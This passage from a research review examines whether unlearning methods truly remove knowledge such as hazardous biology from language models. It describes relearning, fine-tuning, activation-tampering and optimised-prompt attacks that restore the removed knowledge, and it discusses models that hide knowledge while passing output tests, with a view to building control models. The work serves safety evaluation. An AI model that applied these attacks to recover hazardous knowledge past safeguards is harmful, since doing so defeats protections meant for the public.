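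The result in the last row is even harder to explain away because it involved no training. Łucki and colleagues found the direction in which the original and unlearned models' activations differed on average at each layer, and removed that direction while the unlearned model ran. The RMU model then scored as well as the original. The information needed to answer must have been in its weights, since removing the direction was the only change.

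They also tried reading answers directly from the activations at each layer. This worked well on the original model from about layer 19, but on the RMU model the best layer reached 31.8% accuracy, not far above chance. The method found almost none of the knowledge in a model that demonstrably still had nearly all of it. The similarly low results from Li and colleagues' probes are therefore no evidence that RMU removed anything.

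### Benign relearning

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had already looked at how little the fine-tuning text needs to contain. It calls an attack "benign relearning" if the text doesn't include the test answers and is either harmless or only loosely related to the test.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter novels and related material, then applied unlearning to remove what it had learned. To test relearning, they fine-tuned the model again on passages from the same books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked about the character who campaigns for house-elves, the model answered "Emily" before relearning and "Hermione Granger" afterwards. In a similar test on TOFU, a model had to name a book that the relearning text never mentioned. In both tests, relearning recovered the missing words more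 than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light.

Relearning worked less well after heavier unlearning. More relearning didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate dropped after about 40 steps. A researcher using the same attack on the same model can therefore reach different conclusions depending on when they stop.

For WMDP, GPT wrote paragraphs of general background for 15 of the questions, based on public articles, and the paragraphs were checked to make sure none answered a test question directly. Each model answered 70 questions without seeing the answer options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B scored 5.92. Unlearning with small add-on matrices, by gradient ascent, gradient difference or NPO, lowered the score to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning from the background paragraphs raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2.

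These scores are weaker evidence than the multiple-choice results. The grades reflect how relevant and useful an answer looks, and models treated with gradient ascent often produce gibberish. Some of the rise from 1 to 5 may only show that the models relearned how to write sentences from a few paragraphs of ordinary prose. The mixed results for RMU also suggest that written answers are weaker evidence. Relearning easily restored the RMU model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get it to complete sentences with the forgotten material.

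A smaller experiment suggests why retraining on text that looks unrelated can restore unlearned knowledge. The researchers trained a model to memorise long lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" occurred repeatedly, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced that pair. They then retrained it on pieces of the lists that stopped at "Anthony". Although "Mark" never appeared in these pieces, its probability after "Anthony" rose. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, 17 steps of relearning restored it in every test. With five repetitions it came back in 97% of tests, with three in 23%, and with one it never came back. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not removed the link between them, which was stronger the more often the pair had appeared in the original lists.

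The relearning text mattered too. English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of women's names did so 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that topic plays only a limited part and that relearning depends mainly on sentence structure shared with the forget set. It reports that varying the structure of the forget set before unlearning makes benign relearning consistently less effective. If structure is the main factor, an attack using text on the right topic but with the wrong sentence structure could fail on a model that still has the knowledge, so researchers should try several kinds of text before they call a model incapable.

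### Eight methods and eleven attacks

These studies each tried a few methods, but Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight copies of the model during unlearning with each method. They added one more public model, for a total of 65, and attacked every model in eleven ways. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. The other six altered the weights or internal activations, which they call model tampering.

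The table shows accuracy on the biology part of WMDP for five of the methods, using the best copy from each. The last column is a conversation score out of 10. ELM trains a model to respond to the forgotten subject as a novice might, and TAR is designed specifically to withstand fine-tuning.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
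| None (original) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

The other three methods ended at 64% or 65%. The best tampering attack on circuit breaking gained 40 points, but the best of five prompt attacks gained only two, so testing with prompts alone would make the method look excellent. Fine-tuning was especially effective. Che and colleagues report that it can undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning for thousands of steps. Some of the fine-tuning text came from the forget set, so part of the gain could be new learning, although 16 steps leave little time for it.

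TAR was the only method that kept the score low, and it left a model that could barely hold a conversation. But a badly damaged model can still recover. Gradient difference did almost as much damage, and that model's score went back up to 67%.

A test that uses only prompts gives a lower bound on what a model can do. The most useful result for auditors may be that, across the 65 models, the success of fine-tuning predicted the success of the best prompt attack and usually exceeded it. A developer could therefore use a short fine-tuning run as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might bring out. *TamperBench* (2026) extends this kind of testing, but it mainly measures whether tampering makes a model comply with harmful requests, so it tests refusals more than forgotten facts.

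### Predicting recovery from inside the model

Relearning attacks take effort, so it would be useful to predict from a measurement of the unlearned model whether its knowledge would come back. Researchers published two candidate measurements in 2026, but neither can yet replace the attack.

Ataee and Triantafillou use a measure called sensitivity shift to track how much unlearning changes a model's response to a given kind of text. They applied 11 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned each resulting model on 50 documents from the forget set. Three methods had hardly changed the model, and fine-tuning hardly changed its score. Five had changed it noticeably on the forget set but little on general text, and those models regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. The model unlearned with RMU regained almost everything it had lost. The remaining three methods had damaged the model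 on both kinds of text, and it regained about one point at most.

Across the 11 models, those with a larger shift on the forget set tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation would have been negative if larger internal changes meant that more of the knowledge was gone. But it is less informative than it looks, because three of the models were barely changed by unlearning, had nothing to regain, and rank lowest on both measures. Among the five models in the middle group, the largest shift came from direct preference optimisation, the refusal training that Łucki and colleagues also used, and that model had lost only 9% of its accuracy before fine-tuning. Counting the points regained makes methods that removed little look better than they are. The recovery rate, which divides by the original model's score, would have allowed a fairer comparison.

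The shift is more useful for spotting models like the last three, which fail to recover only because they are broken. Even for those, Che and colleagues' result for gradient difference suggests that a stronger attack might bring the knowledge back. Fine-tuning on fifty documents did not restore it, but that result depends on the attack as well as the model.

The second candidate comes from Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. Like Deeb and Roger, they define success through mutual information, but about a different quantity. Their Y records whether a piece of text belonged to the forget set, not the answer to a question. They compare the activations B of the original model with the activations U of the unlearned one, and divide the information about Y into a part found only in B and a part found in both:

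I(Y; B) = information only in B + information shared by B and U.

They call the shared part residual knowledge. To estimate it, they train two simple probes, one for each model, to recognise forget-set text and make matching predictions. Since Y has two values, residual knowledge can't exceed one bit. On TOFU, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.32 after gradient difference, 0.26 after NPO and 0.08 after RMU. A model retrained without the forget set had 0.002 bits, which is a good sign that the measure is close to zero when the knowledge is really absent.

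Residual knowledge also correlated with vulnerability to fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues applied two attacks developed by Łucki and colleagues and found that the attacks' results had correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of fine-tuning, depending on the model family. For a standard test of whether a model has seen a text before, the correlations were 0.39 to 0.51.

In the audit, RMU has the lowest residual knowledge of the five methods in all three model families, yet Łucki and colleagues restored nearly everything it had hidden with ten examples. The audit's ranking conflicts even more with results on facts added by fine-tuning, which is what TOFU contains. On the random birthdays, Deeb and Roger recovered most of what RMU had hidden but little of what gradient difference had hidden, the reverse of the audit's ranking. The datasets differ, so this isn't a strict contradiction. But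 RMU's scrambling probably defeats these probes too, so its low figure is weak evidence about what remains in the weights.

Goel and colleagues point out that their estimate is a lower bound and recommend it for catching failures, which is a sound use. An estimated residual of 0.41 bits is good reason to reject a model as an inability control. An estimate of 0.08 bits is no reason to accept one, because the true residual could be higher.

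### A method that mostly holds

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025). Its method, JensUn, trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions from the forget set and to keep its original output on everything else. JensUn uses a bounded loss that changes the model gently at first, so training can continue for a long time without wrecking the model.

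They tested it on facts from pretraining, which Deeb and Roger consider the hard case. The forget set has 100 questions on five historical subjects, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. The answers are names, dates and places that a model is unlikely to guess. The scoring is also strict, because a fact counts as remembered if the model answers correctly on any of 15 paraphrases of the question, each asked with and without solved examples in front. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct remembered 76% of the facts by this standard before unlearning.

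They then fine-tuned the unlearned models for 600 steps, either on 200 general-knowledge questions from other fields or on the retain set, which covers related events such as other space missions and eruptions. In the table, KL-Div closely resembles JensUn but uses a more common loss.

| Method and unlearning steps | After unlearning | After general questions | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
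| Gradient difference, 400 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL-Div, 400 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The test can find hidden facts, since about half of them returned with two of the methods. After 400 steps of JensUn, almost none did. The model still worked, since a judge preferred its answers to the original model's on general requests about half the time.

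The 200-step model, however, still held nearly a quarter of the facts, which only fine-tuning on the retain set revealed. This model used the default setting and looked perfect after unlearning. Fine-tuning it on general questions brought back only 3% of the facts, the same as for the 400-step model. If the researchers had used only the general questions, they would have had no reason to prefer one model to the other. Fine-tuning on some third kind of text might similarly reveal facts that remain in the 400-step model.

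Singh and colleagues also tried a stronger test, close to Deeb and Roger's procedure. They retrained the model on the forgotten questions for two of the five subjects and tested it on the other three. It got 3 of the 60 held-out questions right after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. The original model scored 76%, so 9 out of 60 is a recovery rate of about 20%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rates for facts from pretraining were all at least 88%. In a separate run, Singh and colleagues unlearned only the 20 Salem questions and retrained on 2, 5 or 10 of them. The model then answered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of the remaining 15 and 1 of the remaining 10 correctly.

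These samples are small. With 9 correct answers out of 60, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 26%, and with 1 out of 10, it could be as high as 39%. The experiment rules out the near-complete recovery that other methods show, but it can't distinguish a model that has lost the ability entirely from one that has kept a fifth of it.

The kind of fact may also matter. The researchers chose obscure ones. The original model gave each token of the right answer a typical probability of about 17%, compared with 59% for questions about celebrities in another benchmark. Weakly learned facts may be easier to erase, as the repeated names in Hu and colleagues' experiment suggest. JensUn did less well on the celebrities, where up to 16% of the facts remained after unlearning, before any relearning. The relearning tests cover only the five obscure subjects.

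RMU's row in the table is another reason for caution. Its score rose by only 3 points after fine-tuning on the general questions and 12 after fine-tuning on the retain set, yet every other study that tested RMU with multiple-choice questions found that fine-tuning easily reversed it. These settings may have made RMU more thorough, or recovery may be harder to detect with open questions on a three-billion-weight model, as Hu and colleagues' failure to restore RMU's sentence completions suggests. If the second explanation is right, some of JensUn's apparent durability is due to the test.

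Even so, the evidence that a method removed facts learned in pretraining and left a working model is stronger for JensUn than for any other method here. A much more rigorous test would be to run Deeb and Roger's procedure on a JensUn-trained model, with several hundred independent facts instead of five clusters of twenty. The model would still need changes before it could serve as a good control, because it outputs "No idea" where a model that hides its knowledge would more likely give a wrong answer, and a detector could tell them apart by that alone.

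## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

When an unlearned model's score rises after fine-tuning, the training may have revealed knowledge the model still had, or it may have taught the model something new. We can't tell which from the new score or the number of training steps. Deeb and Roger's method retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. It works only if learning the first group of facts doesn't help the model with the second. That condition can fail even when no fact in one group states or implies a fact in the other.

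### Attacks that teach

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, checked this condition on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. They chose Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, because it could not have been trained on the answers. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions from TOFU and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly.

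Phi-1.5 had nothing to recover, so the whole rise came from the fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations in TOFU. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* quotes a likely example, a set of questions about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an author born in Kuwait City. A model can guess his birthplace from his surname, and a few similar examples may teach it that such guesses work. Some of the rise may also come from practice with the multiple-choice format. Whatever the cause, an unlearned model would probably gain these points too, and researchers would count them as recovered knowledge.

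Prompts can also add information. One of Łucki and colleagues' attacks uses an automated search to find a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. With this string, the model answered about 55% of nearly 1,300 biology questions correctly. Storing those correct answers at two bits each takes about 1,430 bits, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the string could hold all of them.

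A string can have enough room for the answers without containing them, and the search used fewer than ten sample questions. But the search also steers the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, so the string could have picked up some answers that way. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the test questions until it overfitted, then used that copy to search for a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the untouched model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. This shows that a string can raise the score of a model that has had nothing removed. It is weaker evidence that the string contained answers, because the untouched model already knew some biology and the string may have helped it use that knowledge. A second search, using a copy that had never seen the test, would have separated these explanations.

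The apparent recovery also depends on how researchers score the answers. With such a string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues counted its most probable answer letter, but only 26.3% when they judged the text it wrote. Fine-tuning similarly restored accuracy on answer letters but not accuracy based on the probability of the full answer text, especially in models unlearned with NPO. In these cases, the attacks may have taught the models little more than how to pick letters.

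Feng and colleagues recommend that researchers set an "injection budget", a stated limit on how much information an attack may add. The limit would be hard to enforce because, as they acknowledge, their ways of measuring injected information are rough.

Their objection does not overturn the main findings on relearning, because Łucki and colleagues restored nearly all of the RMU model's score by training it on ten examples of general biology, and all of it with a method that required no training. The objection matters more when a model is fine-tuned for longer on questions from the same collection as the test, as in Deeb and Roger's work.

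### Relearning in models that never learned

*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) shows how much an image classifier can seem to remember about a class of pictures even when it lacks that knowledge. The researchers tried to restore a classifier's ability to recognize a class it was supposed to have forgotten. A classifier first turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features. A final layer, called the head, then turns the features into a score for each class.

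Their procedure passes randomly generated lists of numbers to the head and uses no pictures. For each remaining class, it keeps the lists that the head classifies most confidently and leaves their labels unchanged. It also keeps the lists that the head classifies least confidently, but relabels them as the forgotten class. It then retrains only the head on both groups.

The researchers applied this procedure to classifiers treated with ten unlearning methods and to classifiers they had trained from scratch without the class. The table shows some of these models' accuracy on real pictures of the missing class from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

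| Model | Average before | Lowest after | Average after | Highest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 12.2% | 32.7% | 54.1% |
| Finetune | 0% | 12.9% | 32.0% | 54.2% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 20.5% | 33.2% | 47.1% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 76.9% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| DELETE | 0% | 89.0% | 95.2% | 97.7% |

The paper gives the last three columns as triplets, such as (12.20, 32.72, 54.10) for the retrained classifiers. The researchers ran the experiment ten times, leaving out a different class each time, and each triplet gives the lowest, average and highest accuracy across those ten classes. The range shows how much the classes differ, not a margin of error.

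On average, the retrained classifiers learned to recognise a third of the pictures of a class they had never seen. They had no hidden knowledge of the class, and retraining showed them no examples of it. They probably succeeded because a classifier tends to be unsure about pictures of an unfamiliar class, so a head that has learned to apply the missing label whenever the classifier is unsure will often be right.

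Models unlearned with SCRUB and Finetune regained about as much on average as a model that had never learned the class gained, while Bad Teacher and DELETE had clearly left most of what they were supposed to remove. Without the first row for comparison, all four unlearning methods would appear to have failed.

### Subtracting what an ignorant model would gain

The remedy is to give the same fine-tuning to a never-trained reference, a model trained in the same way as the original but without the forget set. Its score after fine-tuning shows how much the attack teaches, including any gains from format practice or lucky patterns in the questions. Researchers can then calculate

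excess recovery = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference),

where each term is a model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

In an invented example, the unlearned model scores 60%, the reference 35% and the original 65%. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate, which divides the unlearned model's score by the original's, is 60/65, or 92%. The unlearned model's excess over the reference is 25 points out of a possible 30, or 83%. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there, but the recovery rate is much more misleading for a model that has lost everything. Such a model would score about 35%, like the reference, so its recovery rate would be 54% even though its excess would be zero.

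All three models need the same number of training steps, the same examples and an equally thorough search over settings. If researchers try thirty settings on the unlearned model and only one on the reference, they will find an excess even if there is none.

Excess recovery can also be negative. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained ones after giving each model 20 examples of the forgotten material and 50 updates. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, every unlearned model regained more than the retrained one, so the unlearned models had probably kept some of it. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten digits than the retrained one. Each result comes from a single run, with only 128 generated images per measurement.

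A model that learns more slowly than an ignorant one is a poor imitation of one. The unlearning may have made it resistant to training, or damaged it in the way Ataee and Triantafillou found with gradient ascent. A developer worried about misuse might welcome the resistance, but someone who needs an inability control should want an excess close to zero and treat a clearly negative one as a defect.

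Building the reference model takes a lot of compute when the knowledge was learned in pretraining, so most studies of relearning in language models did without one. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come closest. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles restored the circuit-broken model's score but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, and this comparison served the same purpose as the calculation above.

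### Inventing facts

Researchers can use less compute by inventing the facts. No model can have learned an invented fact in pretraining, so researchers know which models have seen it, and they need to repeat only the short training that introduced it. Deeb and Roger did this with their random birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, retrained it the same way as the others, and tested it on the held-out people. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2%.

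If the original model scored close to 100%, an ignorant model's recovery rate on the birthdays would be about 31%, not the 25% expected from guessing. Recovery rates after unlearning with gradient difference or wrong answers were under 35%, so there would be almost no recovery beyond what an ignorant model achieves.

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a more elaborate version. They further trained a pretrained model on encyclopedia text mixed with two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. For the reference model, they repeated the same training from the same starting point without the facts to forget. Because the training includes facts to keep, going back to the original pretrained model, which would otherwise be a perfect way to "unlearn", would also lose facts that the model should keep.

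They did this with nine small models from five families, using several random seeds (numbers that control the randomness in training). This gave 45 combinations of model and seed, which the paper calls cells. They then used various methods to produce 820 candidate unlearned models and compared them with the references.

Studies often judge unlearning by how closely a model's outputs match those of a retrained model on the sentences used in training. Yang and Yeung took candidates that scored well on this criterion and tested them with paraphrases not used in training or unlearning. The candidates gave the answers they were supposed to have forgotten about 17 times the probability expected for facts they had never learned (a difference of 2.82 nats, the unit of natural logarithms). Models could therefore score well on the criterion when they had retained the facts and only stopped producing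 them in the familiar wording.

When the researchers paraphrased the facts, they found signs of remaining knowledge in 77% to 87% of the candidate models from methods that train directly on the model's outputs, including gradient ascent and NPO. A reference model that was never trained on the facts is therefore useful only if the comparison includes reworded questions.

To detect remaining knowledge, Yang and Yeung ranked each candidate's errors on the forgotten facts against its errors on new invented facts, after subtracting the original pretrained model's errors on both. If a candidate has really forgotten, its results on the two groups should be mixed together. But with m forgotten facts and n new ones, even the most extreme ranking has a probability of

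1 / (number of ways to choose m items from m + n)

of happening by chance. They had four forgotten facts in each cell. With four new ones, the smallest possible probability is 1/70, which is too large to reject any candidate when testing up to 20 at once. Their first version of the test accordingly rejected none of the 820, and could not have rejected any, however much a candidate remembered. With 16 new facts, the smallest probability is 1/4,845, and the test rejected 498. New invented facts cost almost nothing, because researchers only have to ask about them.

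The larger test worked well on models whose status the researchers knew. On a separate set of wordings, it rejected in every cell the model that still had all the facts, and it accepted the reference in 44 of 45 cells. But four facts per cell is a very small sample, and the largest model has only 1.7 billion weights.

Invented facts can still be guessable. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers, 20 for each fictional author, and a language model wrote them in a fairly uniform style. Yang and Yeung retrained a model without some of these authors and measured its error on questions about them. The error was between 0.5 and 2 nats, compared with about 8 nats on new questions about facts the model had never learned. The retrained model could predict much of the missing material from the authors it had seen. This supports Feng and colleagues' explanation for the rise in Phi-1.5's score. Random years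 of birth are much better than fictional biographies for telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge.

### How much two retrainings differ

Training involves chance, so two models retrained on the same data will not behave identically. Yang and Yeung picked one cell from each model family, built its reference three times, and measured how much the versions differed on each forgotten fact. The 90th percentile of these differences ranged from 0.82 nats in the most consistent family to 2.92 in the least. A difference of 2.92 nats means that one version assigned an answer about 19 times the probability that another did, though neither had seen the fact.

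A researcher with only one reference could mistake this variation for remaining knowledge. Suppose another unlearned model reaches 40% after fine-tuning, the original again reaches 65%, and three references reach 31%, 35% and 40%. The excess recovery is then 26%, 17% or zero, depending on which reference the researcher uses. For the model that reached 60%, it is between 80% and 85% with any of the three. One reference may therefore be enough to show that a model has kept its knowledge, but several are needed to show that the knowledge is gone.

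The image study has a related weakness. For each of the ten classes, Dehghani and colleagues subtract the reference's score from the unlearned model's, but they report only the largest difference. For Finetune, that difference is +0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though Finetune's lowest, average and highest accuracies all nearly match the reference's. A second retrained classifier would probably also beat the first on at least one class. The average difference across classes, with its spread over several retrainings, would be more informative.

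Yang and Yeung also tested the reference itself against strict limits, and other studies could do the same. They had first planned to accept a candidate only if it passed the test for remaining knowledge and kept its other abilities within fixed limits. Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed, but the reference passed in only 1 of the 45 cells, so the limits were too strict for the low pass rate to count against unlearning.

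The researchers then set new limits based on the variation between retrainings, and 38 candidates passed. Of these, 29 belonged to the Qwen family, where the references varied most. When they applied the strictest family's tolerance to all of them, only four passed. When references vary widely, a candidate can fall within their range more easily, so passing is weaker evidence of ignorance.

### References that already know the subject

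Most of these reference models skipped only a later stage of training, so they may have learned the material in pretraining. Wu and Lim (2026), in *DecisionUnlearn-Bench*, studied models that sort customers' messages by purpose. To make a reference model for a dataset with 77 categories of banking enquiry, they removed every training example of four categories and trained again from the same pretrained model. The reference model still put between 21% and 31% of the removed messages in the right category. On a second dataset, with 151 categories, the figure was between 51% and 78%.

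The model had never been trained on these categories, but it could use their names to choose between them. For example, a message about a lost card is easy to classify when one option mentions lost cards. Wu and Lim then replaced the names and descriptions with meaningless codes and trained again. Accuracy on the removed banking categories fell to zero. On the second dataset, the reference model classified one of 791 messages correctly in one group of categories and none in the other two groups.

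The number of options also mattered. When one reference model chose from 12 banking categories instead of 77, with the other options picked at random, its accuracy on the removed categories rose from 27% to 80%. A reference model's ignorance depends on the test, so researchers have to give both models the same questions with the same options.

The excess-recovery calculation is also less precise if the reference learned the subject in pretraining. If the original reaches 65% and the reference reaches 60%, only 5 points separate them, and a small measurement error could move the result from zero to 100%. Researchers would get a more precise result from questions on which the two models differ more. For real subjects such as virology, this problem disappears only if the reference's pretraining also left out the subject.

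### Removals that leave no visible trace

Even a perfect reference is of limited use if the measurement can't distinguish it from the original. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, trained 502 models on two datasets to study this problem. They removed single training examples by retraining from scratch, so they knew each removal was exact. They then applied a membership test, which estimates from a model's outputs or activations whether its training data included a given example.

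The test missed many of the removals. For 7.8% of the examples, it detected the removal only after the researchers gave it more of the models' activations than the part that feeds directly into the answer. For others, it detected nothing with any measurement they tried. The models were the same throughout, so these misses reflected the limits of the test.

They also prove a limit on tests that apply a weighted sum to a shared set of measurements. Suppose there are n possible removals, and the test must respond to each one strongly while responding to any other at most ρ times as strongly. It then needs at least

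n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²)

independent measurements. With 1,000 possible removals and a required ratio of ten to one (ρ = 0.1), that is at least 91. A test with only 36 could not meet this standard for all of them, even if every removal were perfect.

Removing a single example is an extreme case, since one picture among thousands may barely affect a model. Removing a whole subject should make a much larger difference. Still, a measurement should clearly distinguish the reference from the original model before anyone treats similar results as proof that an unlearned model matches the reference.

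### Comparing whole relearning curves

The excess-recovery calculation can also fail if the fine-tuning goes on too long. Suppose the original model, the unlearned model and the reference all score 65% after 500 steps. The formula then gives 0/0. But if the unlearned model reached that score in 20 steps and the reference took 400, the unlearned model had almost certainly kept some of the knowledge. Researchers can see this difference in speed only if they record the scores throughout training.

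Scores can also rise and fall during training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* re-examined an earlier benchmark's conclusion that text closer to the forgotten subject restores more knowledge. The benchmark measured each model after one pass through its text, so models given longer texts received more training. When the paper used the same number of training steps for every text and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage of closer text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "lorem ipsum" filler did about as well as passages about the books. Taking the best score favours whichever model is scored more times, so the reference model should be scored as many times as the model it is compared with.

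Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, combine the whole curve into one number. If E(t) is the model's error on the forget set after t steps of relearning and E* is the error of a fully trained model, then

delay = sum over steps of [E(t) − E*].

The delay is small for a model that relearns at once and large for one that takes hundreds of steps, so it distinguishes the two models in the example above. A single score after 500 steps could not do this.

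Tran and Woo treat a larger delay as better, and their unlearning method adds random noise to the weights partly to increase it. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the largest possible delay depends on the model's starting error and on how hard its weights are to optimise. A method can therefore raise the delay by making the model difficult to train, without removing the knowledge. An inability control should instead match the reference's delay, within the variation between retrainings.

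A model that starts relearning with a higher score may finish with a higher one without having learned any faster. Wu and Lim therefore report the score before relearning separately from the gain, which led them to different conclusions about two models of similar size.

Relearning can also expose hiding that tests of a model's answers miss. Yang and Yeung took models that still had all the invented facts and subtracted 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers' tokens. In 12 of the 45 cells, these models passed every test based on outputs, including the comparison with the reference. The researchers note that such a model relearns instantly, so its relearning curve would reveal that it still had the facts.

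For skills, which researchers can't divide into unrelated facts, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* offers a related measure. Before the model trains on each new example, researchers record its prediction error on the correct answer. They subtract the finished model's average error on fresh examples, then add up the differences:

excess description length = sum over examples of [error before training on the example − final error on fresh examples].

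The total excess loss, in bits, estimates how much the model learned from the training that also helps with new examples. Suppose two models finish with the same accuracy. One was hiding the skill, and its loss is one bit above its final level on each of 20 examples before it performs normally, for a total of 20 bits. The other has to learn the skill, and its loss might average half a bit above its final level over 5,000 examples, for a total of 2,500 bits.

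The paper develops this with mathematics and toy models, some of which show why a small total doesn't prove that the model already had the skill. A model can learn a great deal from a single example if it settles which of several rules applies. Learning the answer format can also add to the total early in training, even if the model already has the skill. For random facts such as birthdays, the total is close to zero even when the model memorises every one, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict the next person's. To interpret a model's total, researchers would therefore need totals from one model known to have the skill and another known to lack it.

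## Removal during training and by distillation

Unlearning a subject from a finished model usually leaves much of it in the weights. Filtering the subject out instead requires finding nearly all the text about it before pretraining begins. Some researchers therefore train a new model to copy an unlearned one, hoping that only the abilities the unlearned model still shows will carry over. Others train a model on all the text but confine what it learns about the unwanted subject to a few chosen weights, which they later delete.

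### Copying only what the teacher shows

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Ordinary pretraining pushes a model towards the one token that came next in the text, while distillation pushes the student towards the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. With T(w) and S(w) for the probabilities that teacher and student give to token w, training minimises

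loss = average over the text of the sum over w of T(w) × log [T(w) / S(w)],

which is zero only if the two models agree everywhere.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first unlearn an ability from the teacher, then distil the teacher into a student whose weights start out random. Suppose the teacher still stores the year the World Health Organization was founded, but unlearning has made its outputs the same as they would be if the year were different. The student never has access to the teacher's weights, so it can't pick up the year from them. In terms of Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, let Y be the right answer, θ the student's final weights, and D everything the student trains on, both the texts and the teacher's probabilities. Then

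I(θ; Y) ≤ I(D; Y),

because no training procedure can extract more information from D than D contains.

D has the drawback of including the texts. Lee and colleagues distilled on text that still contained the unwanted material, because filtering it out would have required labelling the whole collection. The student is trained on this text to match the teacher's uninformative predictions about it. As with loss masking, experiments are therefore needed to show whether the student learns anything from the text.

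They tested the idea on a language and on arithmetic. For the language test, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and tried to remove the Korean. For the arithmetic test, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on the four basic operations and tried to remove multiplication and division. For each test, they also trained a reference model without the unwanted material.

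Before unlearning anything, the researchers trained two students to copy the reference model. One started from the original model, which had the ability, and the other from random weights. Both learned to match the reference's outputs almost perfectly, including on the unwanted material. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on that material, the student that started from the original model relearned it much faster than the reference did. The student that started from random weights learned it at about the reference's speed.

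Researchers therefore can't certify a control by its behaviour alone, even if its outputs match those of a truly ignorant model.

Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference with unlearned teachers. They used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on the forget set. Unlearning required examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. They distilled each teacher into a randomly initialized student for as many updates as the original pretraining had taken, then fine-tuned every model on the forget set for 500 steps. They did this at ten learning rates and judged each model by whichever rate had restored the most ability at that point.

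The unlearned models relearned quickly, but their distilled students relearned much more slowly, and some of the students' relearning curves nearly matched the reference's. The method worked on multiplication, which is particularly useful for controls because multiplication is a skill and filtering is best suited to facts. But multiplication problems are easy to label, unlike most of the training that makes a model good at hacking.

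The student distilled from the RMU teacher did worst on arithmetic, probably because its teacher was poor. MaxEnt had cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1% while keeping 80% on addition and subtraction, whereas RMU left 7% on the unwanted operations and only 62% on the others. *DUET* (2026) reports a worse case, in which distilling all the behaviour of a teacher trained to unlearn by gradient ascent removed the target poorly and badly damaged general knowledge.

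### Starting from a damaged copy

Distilling into a random student takes about as much training as pretraining did. To save some of it, Lee and colleagues tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise.

With α at 0, the student is the teacher. With α and β both at 1, it is a new random model. The researchers then distilled the teacher into this copy until it regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained material, or until it had been through the pretraining data once. They call the method UNDO. To measure how deep the removal went, they compared performance P on the forget set after relearning:

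depth = (P of UNDO − P of unlearned model) / (P of filtered model − P of unlearned model).

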